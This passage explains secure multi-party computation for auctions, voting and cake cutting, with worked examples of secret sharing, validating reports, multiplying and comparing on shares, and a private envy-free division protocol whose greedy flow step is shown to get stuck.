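These are the same shares as before. The fractions come from three lines, one for each mask. The line for 75 has height 75 at x = 0 and height 0 at x = 1, so the first server does not need that mask, which it cannot compute. The line for 40 reaches zero at x = 2, and the line for 30 at x = 3. Subtracting all three lines from 51 gives a line with height 51 − 75 − 40 − 30 at x = 0, which is 7 modulo 101.

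The bidder uses the same three keys for the whole list, so the message contains 4,000 numbers and three encrypted keys. At about 33 kilobytes, it is hardly larger than the list itself. The servers always get consistent shares, because any total and any three keys define a line. Two servers hold each key, so a server that loses its keys can recover them from the others. Bidders never have to receive anything from the servers, which helps those behind a firewall.

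This approach gives a weaker guarantee than Shamir's scheme does on its own, because the first server could read the bid if it broke the encryption on the first key.

The masks also do not prevent others from altering a bid. A rival who intercepts the message could change 51 to 52, keep the encrypted keys, and submit the result as a bid of 8 without learning that the original bid was 7. To prevent this, bidders can encrypt their names together with the keys, using a method that reveals any tampering. The servers would then reject a message whose sender does not match the name.

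Cramer, Damgård and Ishai introduced the conversion of keys into shares in *Share conversion, pseudorandom secret-sharing and applications to secure distributed computing*. In general, there is one key for each group of servers of the largest size that must learn nothing, and every server outside the group receives that key. The number of keys grows quickly with the number of servers. Three servers need 3 keys, five with a threshold of three need 10, and nine with a threshold of five need 126. Eleven with a threshold of six need 462, the same as the number of locks on the scientists' cabinet in Shamir's example, because the arrangement is the same. Cramer and colleagues prove that this kind of conversion cannot avoid the growth, so the method suits only a small number of servers.

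### Catching malformed reports

Shares of an invalid number look exactly like shares of a valid one. If the servers add up votes modulo 101, a voter who submits 5 instead of 1 adds five votes to the candidate's total. A voter who submits 100 subtracts one vote, because 100 is equivalent to −1.

The Danish auction relied on the bidders' software to produce valid lists. To cheat, a farmer would have had to write a replacement program and pass it off as the official one. Bogetoft and colleagues considered this too unlikely to be worth protecting against. They add that bidders cannot gain by submitting a list in which the quantity a buyer wants rises with the price or the quantity a seller offers falls.

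They also describe a protection they left out. The bidder uses shorter masks, so that an honest total is an ordinary sum that never wraps around the prime, and the servers reject any total too long to be such a sum. This limits the size of the hidden number, and the servers can then use comparisons on shares to check that the list is positive and rises or falls as it should. But the prime must be about twice as long, 134 bits instead of 65, so all the data is larger and the computation is slower.

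#### A secret mark for cheaters

The cake-cutting protocol checks every report before using it. For each participant, the parties that hold the shares compute whether

- the stated number of intervals is within the agreed limit;
- the endpoints are in order, so that each is at least as large as the one before, and all lie between 0 and Q;
- every interval beyond the stated number is empty and sits at Q.

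Suppose Ben wants to claim time beyond the end of the day and submits 200 to 1,500, followed by the empty interval from 1,000 to 1,000. The order check compares neighbouring numbers in the sequence 0, 200, 1,500, 1,000, 1,000, 1,000. Each comparison produces a shared bit, which is 1 if the two numbers are in order. The bits are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, so their product is 0, which marks Ben as a cheater.

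Nobody sees the results of the three checks. The parties combine them into one shared "cheater" bit for each participant, and open the cheater bits only after checking everybody. They learn that Ben's report was invalid, but not which rule it broke or what it contained.

The checks leave two gaps. First, a participant can overstate their number of intervals, because intervals within the stated number can also be empty. This slows the computation, though it also hides how many intervals they really want. Second, the checks don't test whether a participant's shares lie on a single polynomial, which the Danish submission method ensures automatically.

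#### What to do with a cheater

If any cheater bit is 1, the protocol stops before it computes anything from the reports. Salman and colleagues leave the next step to the group, which can warn the offender and start again, or exclude them. But a participant who keeps cheating after warnings can delay the division indefinitely, and exclusion is a harsh penalty for a typing error, which looks the same as fraud.

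Another option is to keep the bits secret. If c is the cheater bit, the parties can multiply every number in the report by 1 − c, which leaves a valid report unchanged and turns an invalid one into zeros. A report of zeros is a bid of 0 in an auction and a request for nothing in cake cutting. The computation can then continue without anyone learning who cheated. The parties could send the shares of c to the participant who submitted the report, so that someone who made an honest mistake finds out.

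#### Proofs that come with the report

Comparisons on shares require many messages between the servers. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), a draft specification for collecting statistics from users' devices, avoids these comparisons by having each user do most of the computation. Users split their data into shares that add up to the original, so all the shares are needed to rebuild it. One server receives a full-length share, and each of the others can receive a short random seed and generate its share from that.

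To prove that a number lies between 0 and 100, the user writes it as a sum of some of the weights 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 37, and shares seven bits that show which weights to add. For example, 70 is 1 + 32 + 37. The seven weights add up to 100, so no choice of bits can produce a larger number. The servers only have to check that each shared value x is a bit, which is true exactly when x(x − 1) = 0.

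This product is hard to compute on shares, so the user supplies it in a form that the servers can check.

1. The user picks a random number r and takes the line w that has height r at 0 and height x at 1. The user also computes the curve p(z) = w(z)·(w(z) − 1), whose height at 1 is x(x − 1).
2. The user sends the servers shares of x, of r and of the curve's coefficients.
3. Each server computes its share of p(1) by itself. The servers publish these shares and reject the report unless they add up to 0.
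4. The servers pick a random point t, open w(t) and p(t), and check that p(t) equals w(t)·(w(t) − 1).

The last step catches users who send a false curve that equals 0 at 1. Two different curves of this kind meet in at most two points, so with a 64-bit prime, a false curve has less than one chance in a billion billion of passing. If t is not 1, opening w(t) does not reveal x, because the random r hides it.

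For a vote, the servers also check that the entries add up to 1, which they can do with additions alone. A voter then can't submit 5 or 100, or vote for two candidates at once.

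## Computing an outcome on shares

Once the servers hold valid shares of every report, they have to apply the mechanism's rule without rebuilding any report. They break the rule into small operations. Each one takes shares of its inputs and produces shares of its result, so the servers can use the result in the next operation and reveal only the final outcome. An auction needs addition, multiplication and comparison. Addition requires no messages between the servers, multiplication requires a few, and comparing two numbers can take as much work as a hundred or more multiplications.

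The examples again use three servers, a threshold of two and arithmetic modulo 101. The servers hold 7 as the shares 11, 15 and 19, from the line 7 + 4x. They hold 5 as the shares 14, 23 and 32, from the line 5 + 9x.

### Addition

To add 7 and 5, each server adds its share of 7 to its share of 5. The results are 25, 38 and 51, which lie on the line 12 + 13x, so any two servers can rebuild the sum. The first and second compute 2·25 − 38 = 12. This works because adding two lines gives another line, whose value at x = 0 is the sum of the two secrets.

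Subtraction works the same way, as does multiplication by a public number. If each server triples its share of 7, the servers hold 33, 45 and 57, which are shares of 21. To add a public number to a secret, every server adds it to its share. The servers can therefore compute shares of any weighted sum of reports without contacting each other.

### Multiplication

If each server multiplies its own two shares, the results modulo 101 are

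- 11 · 14 = 154, which is 53;
- 15 · 23 = 345, which is 42;
- 19 · 32 = 608, which is 2.

These numbers are points on the curve (7 + 4x)(5 + 9x) = 35 + 83x + 36x². Its height at 0 is the product, 35. Because the curve is a parabola, the servers need three points instead of two to find that height. For any parabola, the height at 0 is three times the height at 1, minus three times the height at 2, plus the height at 3, which here is 3·53 − 3·42 + 2 = 35.

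The servers cannot keep these points as shares of 35, because the threshold has risen from two to three. If they multiplied by another shared number, the new points would lie on a cubic curve, and rebuilding the result would take four servers.

The servers also cannot publish the points, even if everyone is allowed to know the product, because a server that saw all three could factor the parabola into two lines. The first server already knows that the lines have heights 11 and 14 at x = 1, so it could conclude that the secrets are either 7 and 5 or 40 and 64. If no bid can exceed 50, the bids must be 7 and 5.

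Bogetoft and colleagues use the standard solution, in which each server splits its point into new shares before anyone combines them. Suppose the first server hides 53 in the line 53 + 10x, the second hides 42 in 42 + 6x, and the third hides 2 in 2 + 5x. Each server sends the other two their shares and keeps its own.

| | Share for the first server | Share for the second server | Share for the third server |
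|---|---|---|---|
| From the first server, hiding 53 | 63 | 73 | 83 |
| From the second server, hiding 42 | 48 | 54 | 60 |
| From the third server, hiding 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 |
| Three times the first row, minus three times the second, plus the third | 52 | 69 | 86 |

The last row contains shares of 35 on the line 35 + 17x, so any two servers can rebuild the product from their shares. No server knows the slope, 17, because each knows only the slope it picked. The threshold is two again, so the servers can use the result in further multiplications.

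With a threshold of t, the local products lie on a curve of degree 2t − 2, so the servers need 2t − 1 points to find it. Three servers can therefore multiply with a threshold of two, and five with a threshold of three. This is why these protocols assume an honest majority.

The method also assumes that each server reshares the number it actually computed. If the first server shared 54 instead of 53, the result would be 38, and the other servers could not detect the error, because 38 has valid shares too. Commitments make such errors detectable but require many more messages. When Zhou and colleagues ran many multiplications at once with this protection, the messages overflowed the network's buffers, so their system limits how many run at a time and queues the rest.

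#### Preparing random numbers in advance

When servers reshare their products, every server sends a number to every other server. Three servers send 6 numbers per multiplication, and eleven send 110. Ivan Damgård and Jesper Buus Nielsen published a method that needs less communication in 2007. Salman and colleagues use it with later improvements by Chida and colleagues.

1. Before the auction, the servers prepare shares of a random number that nobody knows, here 20. They hold it once on a line, as 23, 26 and 29, and once on a parabola, as 23, 30 and 41.
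2. Each server subtracts its parabola share from its local product. The results are 30, 12 and 62, which all go to one server.
3. That server computes 3·30 − 3·12 + 62, which is 15 modulo 101, and sends it to the others. This is 35 − 20, and it reveals nothing about 35 because the 20 is random and secret.
4. Every server adds 15 to its line share. The results, 38, 41 and 44, are shares of 35.

Leaving aside the preparation, three servers send 4 numbers instead of 6, and eleven send 20 instead of 110.

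Another method, which Donald Beaver published in 1991, uses *multiplication triples*. A triple consists of shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c. To multiply x and y, the servers open d = x − a and e = y − b, and then compute

xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e.

This formula is a weighted sum with public weights d and e, so the servers can evaluate it on their shares without further messages. For example, if a is 3, b is 2 and c is 6, multiplying 7 by 5 gives d = 4 and e = 3, and the formula gives 6 + 8 + 9 + 12 = 35. The servers can use each triple only once, because reusing one would reveal the difference between two bids, as reusing a slope does.

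Triples also work when all the shares are needed to rebuild a secret, so a bid can stay hidden even if all but one of the servers collude. The servers can prepare triples before bidding starts because triples do not depend on the bids. Researchers therefore often count only the *online* work, done after the inputs arrive.

### Comparison

Servers cannot tell from their shares which of two secret numbers is larger. In the example, each server's share of 7 is smaller than its share of 5. Comparing the numbers is hard because addition and multiplication treat each secret as a single number, while the comparison depends on its binary digits, which the servers do not hold.

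To test whether d is at least s, Bogetoft and colleagues start with a subtraction. Suppose the servers hold shares of d = 5 and s = 3, and every number is below 8, so three binary digits are enough. The servers compute shares of 8 + d − s, which is 10, or 1010 in binary. The first of the four digits, the eights digit, is 1 exactly when d is at least s. If d were 3 and s were 5, the result would be 6, or 0110, and the eights digit would be 0.

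The servers extract this digit without opening the 10.

1. They generate random binary digits in shares and combine them into a secret *mask*, here r = 20, or 10100 in binary. They hold shares of each digit and, by taking a weighted sum, of r itself.
2. They compute 64 − r + 10 on their shares and open the result, which is 54. The 64 keeps the opened number positive.
3. Adding r back to 54 gives 74, which is 64 + 10. The 64 does not affect the eights digit, so the eights digit of 54 + r is the answer. The servers know that 54 is 110110 in binary and hold shares of the digits of r, so they can work out this one digit of the sum without learning r.

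Both 54 and 20 have a 0 in the eights column, so the answer is whatever the three lower columns carry into it. Those columns are worth 6 in 54 and 4 in 20. They add up to 10, which is at least 8, so they carry a 1. The answer is 1, which means that 5 is at least 3.

#### Random digits that nobody knows

To generate one binary digit of the mask, every server shares a random number, and the servers add the shares they receive to get shares of a number u that none of them knows. They compute u² on shares and open it, starting again if it is 0. Suppose u² is 81. Modulo 101, 81 has two square roots, 9 and 92 (which is −9), and u is equally likely to be either. The servers divide u by the smaller root, 9, which gives 1 or −1, then add 1 and halve the result to get 1 or 0. They do this on shares, so nobody learns the digit.

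#### Why the mask must be long

In the example, 8 + d − s can be any number from 1 to 15. If the mask were a random number from 0 to 31, the opened number would rule out some difference between d and s for 14 of the 32 possible masks. With a mask of 0, for instance, the servers would open 74, which is possible only if d exceeds s by at least 2. A mask of 20 would hide the difference, because the servers would open 54, which could result from any of the 15 values.

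Each extra bit in the mask halves the chance of a leak. In the Danish auction, the long prime left room for masks about 30 bits longer than the numbers they protected, which cut that chance to roughly one in a billion.

#### Finding the carry quickly

Each of the lower columns affects the carry in one of three ways.

| Column | Digit of 54 | Digit of r | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fours | 1 | 1 | creates a carry |
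| Twos | 1 | 0 | passes on any carry that arrives |
| Ones | 0 | 0 | stops any carry |

The servers hold the digits of r in shares, so they must also compute the effects in shares. With 32-digit numbers, working through the columns one at a time would take 32 steps, each depending on the result of the one before.

Instead, the servers can merge neighbouring columns, because two columns together act like a single one. If the higher column passes carries on, the pair does whatever the lower column does. Otherwise, the pair does whatever the higher column does. The twos and ones columns together stop any carry. Merging them with the fours column gives a group that creates a carry, so the answer is 1.

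The grouping does not affect the result, so the servers can merge 32 columns into 16 pairs at the same time, then into 8 groups, 4, 2 and 1, which takes five stages. Bogetoft and colleagues' basic version needs three *rounds* per stage, where a round is one exchange of messages in which all servers can send at once. They reduce this to one round per stage, and fewer than 10 rounds for the whole comparison, by converting the digits into shares in a different number system.

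#### Comparing without a long mask

Takashi Nishide and Kazuo Ohta published a method in 2007 that does not need a long mask. In *Towards Secure Virtual Elections*, Tassa and Dery (2022) explain the method and count the work it requires. The method uses the fact that a number is below half the prime exactly when its double leaves an even remainder on division by the prime. Modulo 101, doubling 30 gives 60, which is even, while doubling 70 gives 140, which reduces to 39 and is odd.

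To compare bids of 40 and 50, the servers subtract and get −10, which is 91 modulo 101. Doubling 91 gives 182, which is 81 modulo 101. Because 81 is odd, 91 is in the upper half of the range, which represents negative numbers, so 40 is less than 50. The servers do this on shares, and the difficult step is finding the last binary digit of the doubled number modulo 101.

Finding that digit takes 13 rounds and 93 multiplications per binary digit of the prime, plus one more multiplication. For a prime with 65 binary digits, that is 6,046 multiplications. One test is enough if both bids are below half the prime. To compare arbitrary numbers, the servers need three tests and two more multiplications, or 18,140 multiplications in all.

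Testing whether two numbers are equal takes much less work. Modulo a prime p, raising any number except 0 to the power p − 1 gives 1, while 0 stays 0. The servers therefore raise the difference of the two numbers to that power, which takes at most 130 multiplications with a 65-bit prime.

### The second-price auction

The servers have to carry out the same steps for every bid, whatever its value. If they replaced the highest bid only when a higher one arrived, as an ordinary program would, anyone who saw the replacement would know that the new bid was higher. Cryptographers call a computation *oblivious* if its steps don't depend on its inputs, and they call its fixed plan of operations a *circuit*.

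A shared bit can take the place of the decision. Suppose c is 1 if u is less than v, and 0 otherwise. Then, as Salman and colleagues note, the larger of the two numbers is

u + c·(v − u).

The servers multiply whether or not the value will change, and nobody can tell from the messages which happened.

In the auction, the servers keep three numbers in shares: the highest bid so far (H), the second-highest (S) and the number of the leading bidder (W). When they process a bid b from bidder i, they

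1. compute a bit c, which is 1 if H < b, and a bit e, which is 1 if S < b;
2. replace H with H + c·(b − H) and W with W + c·(i − W);
3. replace S with S + e·(m − S), where m is the smaller of b and the old H.

The new H is the larger of b and the old H, so subtracting it from their sum gives the smaller one, m, without another comparison. Each bid therefore requires two comparisons and three multiplications.

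With the bids of 30, 50 and 40, the numbers change as follows.

| | c | e | H | S | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First bidder bids 30 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 1 |
| Second bidder bids 50 | 1 | 1 | 50 | 30 | 2 |
| Third bidder bids 40 | 0 | 1 | 50 | 40 | 2 |

The servers hold all these numbers only as shares. At the end, they open W and S, which show that the second bidder wins and pays 40. They delete their shares of H, so nobody learns that the winner bid 50.

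The circuit also handles ties and minimum prices. If two bids are equal, the earlier bidder keeps the lead, because c is 1 only for a strictly higher bid. A seller with a minimum price of 45 can submit it in shares as the starting value of both H and S. The second bidder then wins at 45. If W is still 0 at the end, nobody has bid above the minimum, and the lot is unsold.

#### A tree instead of a queue

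If the servers process bids one at a time, each update must wait for the previous one, so 1,024 bidders require 1,023 successive comparisons. Arranging the comparisons in a tree is much faster because the servers can handle many pairs of bidders at once and then merge the results.

In the example, the servers first group the first and second bidders. The highest bid in this group is the second bidder's 50, and the second-highest is 30. The third bidder forms a group alone, with a highest bid of 40. To merge the groups, the servers compare 50 with 40, and the second bidder stays in the lead. The second-highest bid overall must be either the other group's highest bid, 40, or the leading group's second-highest, 30. One more comparison selects 40.

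The servers can use even fewer comparisons by finding the price after they have found the winner. The second-highest bidder can only have lost to the winner, so the servers only need to keep a list of the bids that each group's leader has beaten directly. When two groups merge, the servers keep the winning leader's list, which takes one multiplication per entry, and add the other leader's bid to it. After ten levels, the winner's list has ten bids, and the largest of them is the price.

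At the other extreme, the servers could compare every pair of bids at the same time and count how many rivals each bidder beats. In the example, the first bidder beats nobody, the second beats two and the third beats one. The price is the bid of the bidder who beats all but one rival.

| Method, with 1,024 bidders | Comparisons | Longest run of comparisons that must wait for each other |
|---|---|---|
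| One bid at a time | 2,045 | 1,023 |
| Tree that keeps each group's two highest bids | 1,534 | 19 |
| Tree that keeps the bids each leader has beaten | 1,032 | 14 |
| Every pair at once | 523,776 | 1, followed by equality tests |

The list method adds about 1,000 multiplications to the tree but saves 502 comparisons, each of which would require far more than two multiplications.

### Which mechanisms are cheap

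Comparisons take up most of the running time, so a mechanism that mostly computes sums runs faster than one that has to compare every report with every other. Bogetoft and colleagues point out that in a double auction such as the Danish one, the number of comparisons depends on the number of possible prices. The servers first add up everyone's demand and supply at each price, so more bidders only require more additions. In a first- or second-price auction, the number of comparisons grows with the number of bidders, and the speed of each comparison becomes critical.

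Voting shows the same pattern. In Zhou and colleagues' example, voters with different public weights choose between two proposals. Each server adds up the weighted votes on its own shares, and the servers then need only one comparison to find the winner, regardless of the number of voters.

Tassa and Dery apply this idea to elections in which voters rank all the candidates. Under the Copeland rule, a candidate earns a point for every rival whom a majority ranks lower, and usually half a point for a tie. Each voter submits a table with an entry for every pair of candidates, such as 1 for ranking A above B and −1 for the reverse. If 60 voters prefer A and 40 prefer B, the entries for that pair add up to 20, and the servers only have to test whether this total is positive or zero. With five candidates there are ten totals to test, however many people vote. The servers must still check that each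 ballot is valid, which requires messages for every voter.

The format of the reports also affects how much work the servers do. Suppose bids are whole numbers from 1 to 100, and each bidder submits a list of 100 entries, with a 1 for every price up to their bid and a 0 for every price above it. The servers add their shares of the lists to get shares of the number of bidders who would pay each price. With bids of 30, 50 and 40, two bidders would pay 40 but only one would pay 41, so 40 is the second-highest bid.

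The servers can find this price by repeatedly halving the range, which takes at most seven comparisons, however many bidders there are. They can safely open the result of each comparison, because anyone who knows that the price is 40 could work it out. Then they open everyone's entry for 41. The second bidder's entry is 1 and the others are 0, which identifies the winner and reveals nothing else. If the top two bids are equal, all the entries are 0, and the servers need a separate rule to choose between the tied bidders.

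This format makes each report a hundred times longer. Checking that a list consists of 1s followed by 0s takes about one multiplication per price, which may cancel much of the saving if the servers do not trust the bidders' software. Bidders could instead supply proofs that their lists are valid, like those that Barnes and colleagues designed for statistics. The format suits sales with few possible prices and many bidders, but the tree takes less work for a sale with a million possible prices and ten bidders.

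### Cheaper comparisons

Researchers have greatly reduced the number of rounds a comparison takes. In *Efficient Multi-Party Secure Comparison over Different Domains with Preprocessing Assistance*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2026) list a 2006 protocol that needs 44 online rounds, one by Nishide and Ohta that needs 15, and their own, which needs 2. Their protocol relies on a *dealer*, an outside party that hands out random material beforehand and then takes no further part.

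Their protocol reduces each comparison to the question of whether a shared number, held digit by digit, is smaller than a public one. The same question arises in the earlier example, where the lower columns create a carry unless the last three digits of r are worth less than 2. Those digits are 100, worth 4, and 2 is 010. For each column, the servers compute

shared digit − public digit + 1 + number of higher columns in which the digits differ.

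The result is 0 in some column exactly when the shared number is smaller. Here the results are 2, 1 and 3, none of which is 0, so 4 is not smaller than 2 and there is a carry. The servers do all this without exchanging messages, because one of the two numbers is public.

They then have to turn "one of these is 0" into a shared bit. With three columns, the results can only be whole numbers from 0 to 4, so they use the formula

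(1 − t)(2 − t)(3 − t)(4 − t) / 24,

which equals 1 if t is 0 and 0 if t is 1, 2, 3 or 4. Evaluating it requires the powers of t, which would normally take several multiplications. The dealer therefore supplies shares of a random number and of its powers. The servers open the difference between t and the random number, and from it each server can compute its shares of every power of t. A single round is enough for all the columns.

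The dealer never sees a bid, but it knows the masks. If it colluded with just one server, it could subtract a mask from an opened value to recover the hidden number. The organisers of an auction would therefore need another independent organisation to act as dealer.

The speed-up also depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues' protocol was up to 19.4 times as fast as Rabbit, a leading 2021 system, for ten comparisons over a slow connection. Rabbit was faster for large batches, and always faster on a local network with the largest prime they tried. A tree auction makes most of its comparisons in large batches at the start and only a few at a time in later levels, so the new protocol would help most near the end.

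Other researchers avoid the dealer. *Efficient 2PC for Constant Round Secure Equality Testing and Comparison* (Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for two servers that compares 32-digit numbers with 384 bits of online communication. *Efficient Two-Online-Round Secure Comparison in the Plain Model* (Nuida and Ohata, 2026) presents one that needs two online rounds instead of three and, for 64-digit numbers, sends about a quarter as many bits in total.

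Salman and colleagues compare averages without dividing, but some mechanisms must divide, for example to split a fixed budget in proportion to people's claims. *SoK: Secure Computation over Secret Shares* (Tassa and Zamarin, 2025) surveys protocols for arithmetic and comparisons on shares, particularly the multiplication method of Damgård and Nielsen, as improved by Chida and colleagues, and the comparison method of Nishide and Ohta. The August 2026 revision improves the protocols for division and root extraction, so the servers no longer have to split the number being divided, or the number whose root they want, into binary digits.

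## Hiding intermediate results in a cake-cutting protocol

Servers that compute on shares cannot read the numbers, but they can see which operations they carry out, on which shares, and how often. In an auction or a vote, these operations reveal nothing about the inputs because the servers treat every bid or ballot the same way. In other mechanisms, the next step depends on the participants' preferences, so anyone who watches the steps can learn something about those preferences.

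*Securely Solving Simple Combinatorial Graph Problems* (Aly, Cuvelier and colleagues, 2013) describes delivery companies that want to find the fastest route for a parcel across their combined networks without telling each other which connections they run or how fast their trucks are. Even if the travel times are secret-shared, a typical program explores a town early only if the route to it looks short, so the order of its steps reveals which routes are fast. A list of the existing connections reveals each company's network, and the running time reveals how soon the program found the answer.

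### Making a program oblivious

In *Data-oblivious graph algorithms for secure computation and outsourcing*, Blanton, Steele and Alisagari (2013) require an oblivious algorithm to take the same steps for every input and to read and write memory at locations that do not depend on the data. Programmers have a standard fix for each way an ordinary program breaks these requirements.

When the program would choose between two actions, the servers carry out both and multiply by a secret bit to keep the right result, as they do when updating the highest bid in an auction.

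To change one entry in a list without learning which one, the servers process every entry. Aly and colleagues store the secret position as a row of bits, with a 1 at that position and 0 everywhere else. Suppose the list is 6, 9, 4 and the third entry must become 5. The servers hold shares of the bits 0, 0, 1 and replace each entry l with l + b·(5 − l), where b is the bit for that place. The first two entries stay the same and the third becomes 5, but the servers do identical work on all three. To read an entry, they multiply every entry by its bit and add up the results. Storing the position as a single number would be shorter, but the servers would then have to compare it with every place in the list, and a comparison takes far more work than a multiplication.

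The servers use a graph with every possible link and give the missing ones a secret capacity of zero, whereas the program would use only the links that exist. This wastes computation when few links exist.

The servers make as many passes as the worst input could need, even if they reach the answer sooner. The Bellman–Ford method for shortest routes goes through all the connections repeatedly and normally stops after a pass that finds no shorter route. Aly and colleagues removed this early stop, so with ten towns the servers always make ten passes.

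### The cake-cutting mechanism

The mechanism that Salman and colleagues made private needs all of these remedies. *Truth, justice, and cake cutting* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2013) describes it in full, using the example of researchers who share a computer server. As before, each person values all the hours they want equally and has no use for the rest.

Suppose a machine is free for 24 hours. Dora can use the first 20 hours and Emil the first 12. Their preferences divide the day into the first 12 hours, which both want, the next 8, which only Dora wants, and the last 4, which neither wants.

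The *average demand* of a group is the total length of time that at least one member wants, divided by the number of members. The mechanism works in rounds.

1. Among the people who have not yet received anything, find the group with the smallest average demand for the remaining time.
2. Give this group all the time that any member wants. Each member gets the same amount, made up only of hours they want.
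3. Set aside the group and its time, and repeat until everyone has a piece.

| Group | Hours that at least one member wants | Members | Average demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 20 | 1 | 20 |
| Emil | 12 | 1 | 12 |
| Dora and Emil | 20 | 2 | 10 |

The pair has the smallest average, so each of them gets 10 hours. Emil takes 10 hours of the first stretch, and Dora takes the other 2 and all 8 hours of the second. The last 4 hours stay unused.

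Starting with the smallest average guarantees that an equal division exists. If Emil wanted only the 8-hour stretch, the pair would still average 10 hours, but he would not want that many. His own average would be 8, so the mechanism would serve him first and leave 12 hours for Dora.

The mechanism finds the division by treating time as water in pipes. A source feeds each stretch through a pipe as wide as the stretch is long. A pipe leads from each stretch to every member of the group who wants it, and a pipe as wide as the average demand, here 10, leads from each person to a drain. A *maximum flow* sends as much water from the source to the drain as the pipes allow. Chen, Lai and colleagues prove that it fills every pipe into the drain exactly when no smaller group has a lower average demand. Each person's share of a stretch is the amount that flows to them from it.

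The result is *envy-free*, meaning nobody prefers another person's piece to their own. Dora would get 10 usable hours from Emil's piece, the same as from her own, and Emil would get only 2 from hers. People in later rounds never receive less than those in earlier ones, because if the next group had a lower average than the group just served, the two groups combined would also have had a lower average, and the mechanism would have chosen them both at once.

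#### Why lying does not help

If Dora hid her interest in the second stretch, both would seem to want only the first 12 hours, and she would get 6 hours instead of 10. If she instead claimed 2 of the hours that nobody wants, the total claimed would rise to 22 and each would get 11 hours, but Emil would take all of his from the first stretch. Dora would get 1 hour of that stretch, the 8 hours of the second, and 2 hours she cannot use.

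The same thing happens in larger groups. Suppose s members want D hours between them, so that each gets D/s. If one member's false claims raise the total to D′, each of the others gets D′/s, all of it from the original D hours. The liar is left with at most

D − (s − 1)·D′/s

useful hours, which is less than D/s. A lie can also change which group the mechanism serves first. Someone who would have come later can force an earlier turn only by accepting an amount no larger than the first group's average, and honesty would have brought at least that much. Someone already in the first group can gain by forcing a different choice only if the group served instead has an average at least as high. The other members of the original group then receive at least as much as before, out of the same hours, so no more is left for the liar.

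The proof relies on discarding time that nobody reports wanting. Chen, Lai and colleagues show that a person can otherwise gain by lying. Suppose the machine is free for ten hours, one person wants the first six and the other the first two, and the mechanism splits unwanted time in half, with the earlier half going to the first person. If both report honestly, the first person gets 4 useful hours. If the first person instead claims to want only the first two hours, they get one of those and the earlier half of the other eight, for 5 useful hours.

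The mechanism also does not cover people who like some hours more than others. *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* (2021) proves that for such preferences, no deterministic mechanism can be strategyproof and also guarantee each person a fair share by their own valuation, even with only two people.

### The private version

Salman and colleagues describe their protocol as the first private cake-cutting protocol. *A Cryptographic Moving-Knife Cake-Cutting Protocol* (2012) had already applied cryptography to a different procedure, in which a knife moves along the cake until someone calls out that the part it has passed is a fair share.

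Salman and colleagues' protocol lets the participants act as the servers, with a threshold of half their number, rounded up. With two participants the threshold would be one, so each could read the other's report. Dora and Emil therefore need outside help, and the example below uses three servers with a threshold of two.

#### Sorted endpoints and a table of wishes

Dora secret-shares the numbers 0 and 20, and Emil secret-shares 0 and 12. The servers add the start and end of the day, 0 and 24, to the list and sort the six numbers without opening them. Afterwards they know which shares belong to the fourth-smallest number, but not what it is or who submitted it.

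Each pair of neighbours in the sorted list bounds an interval. For each person and interval, the servers then compute a bit that is 1 if the person wants the interval, meaning that it is not empty and lies inside one of the stretches the person reported. A stretch from a to b contains an interval if a is no later than the interval's start and b is no earlier than its end, so checking one stretch against one interval takes two comparisons.

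| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Interval 3 | Interval 4 | Interval 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start and end | 0 to 0 | 0 to 0 | 0 to 12 | 12 to 20 | 20 to 24 |
| Does Dora want it? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Does Emil want it? | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every entry in this table stays in shares. The table's size depends only on how many people take part and how many stretches each report contains. The servers also keep a secret bit for each interval to record whether it is still available, and one for each person to record whether they have had their turn.

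#### A hidden choice of group

In the simplest version, the servers go through every possible group in a fixed, public order. For each group, they use secret shares to compute the demand, which is the total length of the available intervals that at least one member wants. They keep the best group so far secret-shared, and multiply by a secret bit to replace it whenever the new group has a lower average demand per member. To avoid dividing, they compare (size of best group) × (new demand) with (size of new group) × (best demand).

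| New group | Its demand | Comparison | Best group afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dora | 20 | 0 × 20 < 1 × 50 | Dora |
| Emil | 12 | 1 × 12 < 1 × 20 | Emil |
| Dora and Emil | 20 | 1 × 20 < 2 × 12 | Dora and Emil |

The search starts with an empty group and a demand of 50, which is the number of people times one more than the length of the day. If a group contains anyone who already has a piece, the servers replace its demand with 50, without this revealing to them who has been served. The group's average is then at least 25, while no valid group can average more than 24, so the search never chooses it while anyone is still waiting.

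Twenty people can form more than a million groups, so Salman and colleagues also adapt a faster search by Chen, Lai and colleagues, which finds the largest amount that everyone still waiting could receive at the same time. In the example, this is 10 hours. A flow can fill every pipe into the drain when each has width 10, but 11 hours each would take 22 hours, and the two people want only 20 between them. The largest amount always equals the smallest average demand. The servers find it by repeatedly halving a range of candidates, and the flow for a slightly larger amount shows which people belong to the group.

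#### A fixed graph with secret capacities

Chen, Lai and colleagues draw a new graph for each round, with only the remaining stretches of cake and links to the people who want them. The servers would learn a lot from its shape, so Salman and colleagues use the same graph in every round, with a link from every interval to every person. In the example, it has five intervals, two people and 17 links.

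The capacities are secret. A link from the source to an interval has a capacity equal to the interval's length if the current group is about to receive it, and zero otherwise. A link from an interval to a person has the same capacity, the interval's length, if the person wants the interval and belongs to the group, and zero otherwise. Every link into the drain has a capacity equal to the average demand, even for people outside the group, because no water can reach them. The servers multiply all the capacities by the size of the group to keep the average demand a whole number. With a group of two, the first interval has a capacity of 24 instead of 12.

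### A flow step that gets stuck

The usual way to find a maximum flow is the Ford–Fulkerson method, which repeatedly finds a route with spare capacity and sends as much as possible along it. Salman and colleagues argue that the method becomes a simple greedy search on this graph, where every route from the source to the drain has three links. Their algorithm goes through the intervals and, for each one, through the people, sending as much flow as fits and subtracting that amount from the capacities. It repeats this pass until the flow reaches the expected total.

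This search fails on the example if Dora comes first in the list. In hours, without the doubling, the steps are as follows.

1. Dora gets 10 hours of the first stretch, which fills her link to the drain.
2. Emil gets the remaining 2 hours of the first stretch.
3. Dora has no room for the second stretch, and Emil does not want it.

The flow has reached 12 of the expected 20 hours. Another pass changes nothing, because the first pass has already blocked every route and capacities never grow. In the private version, after each pass the servers open a bit that shows whether the flow is still too small. Here that bit would be 1 every time, so the servers would never finish.

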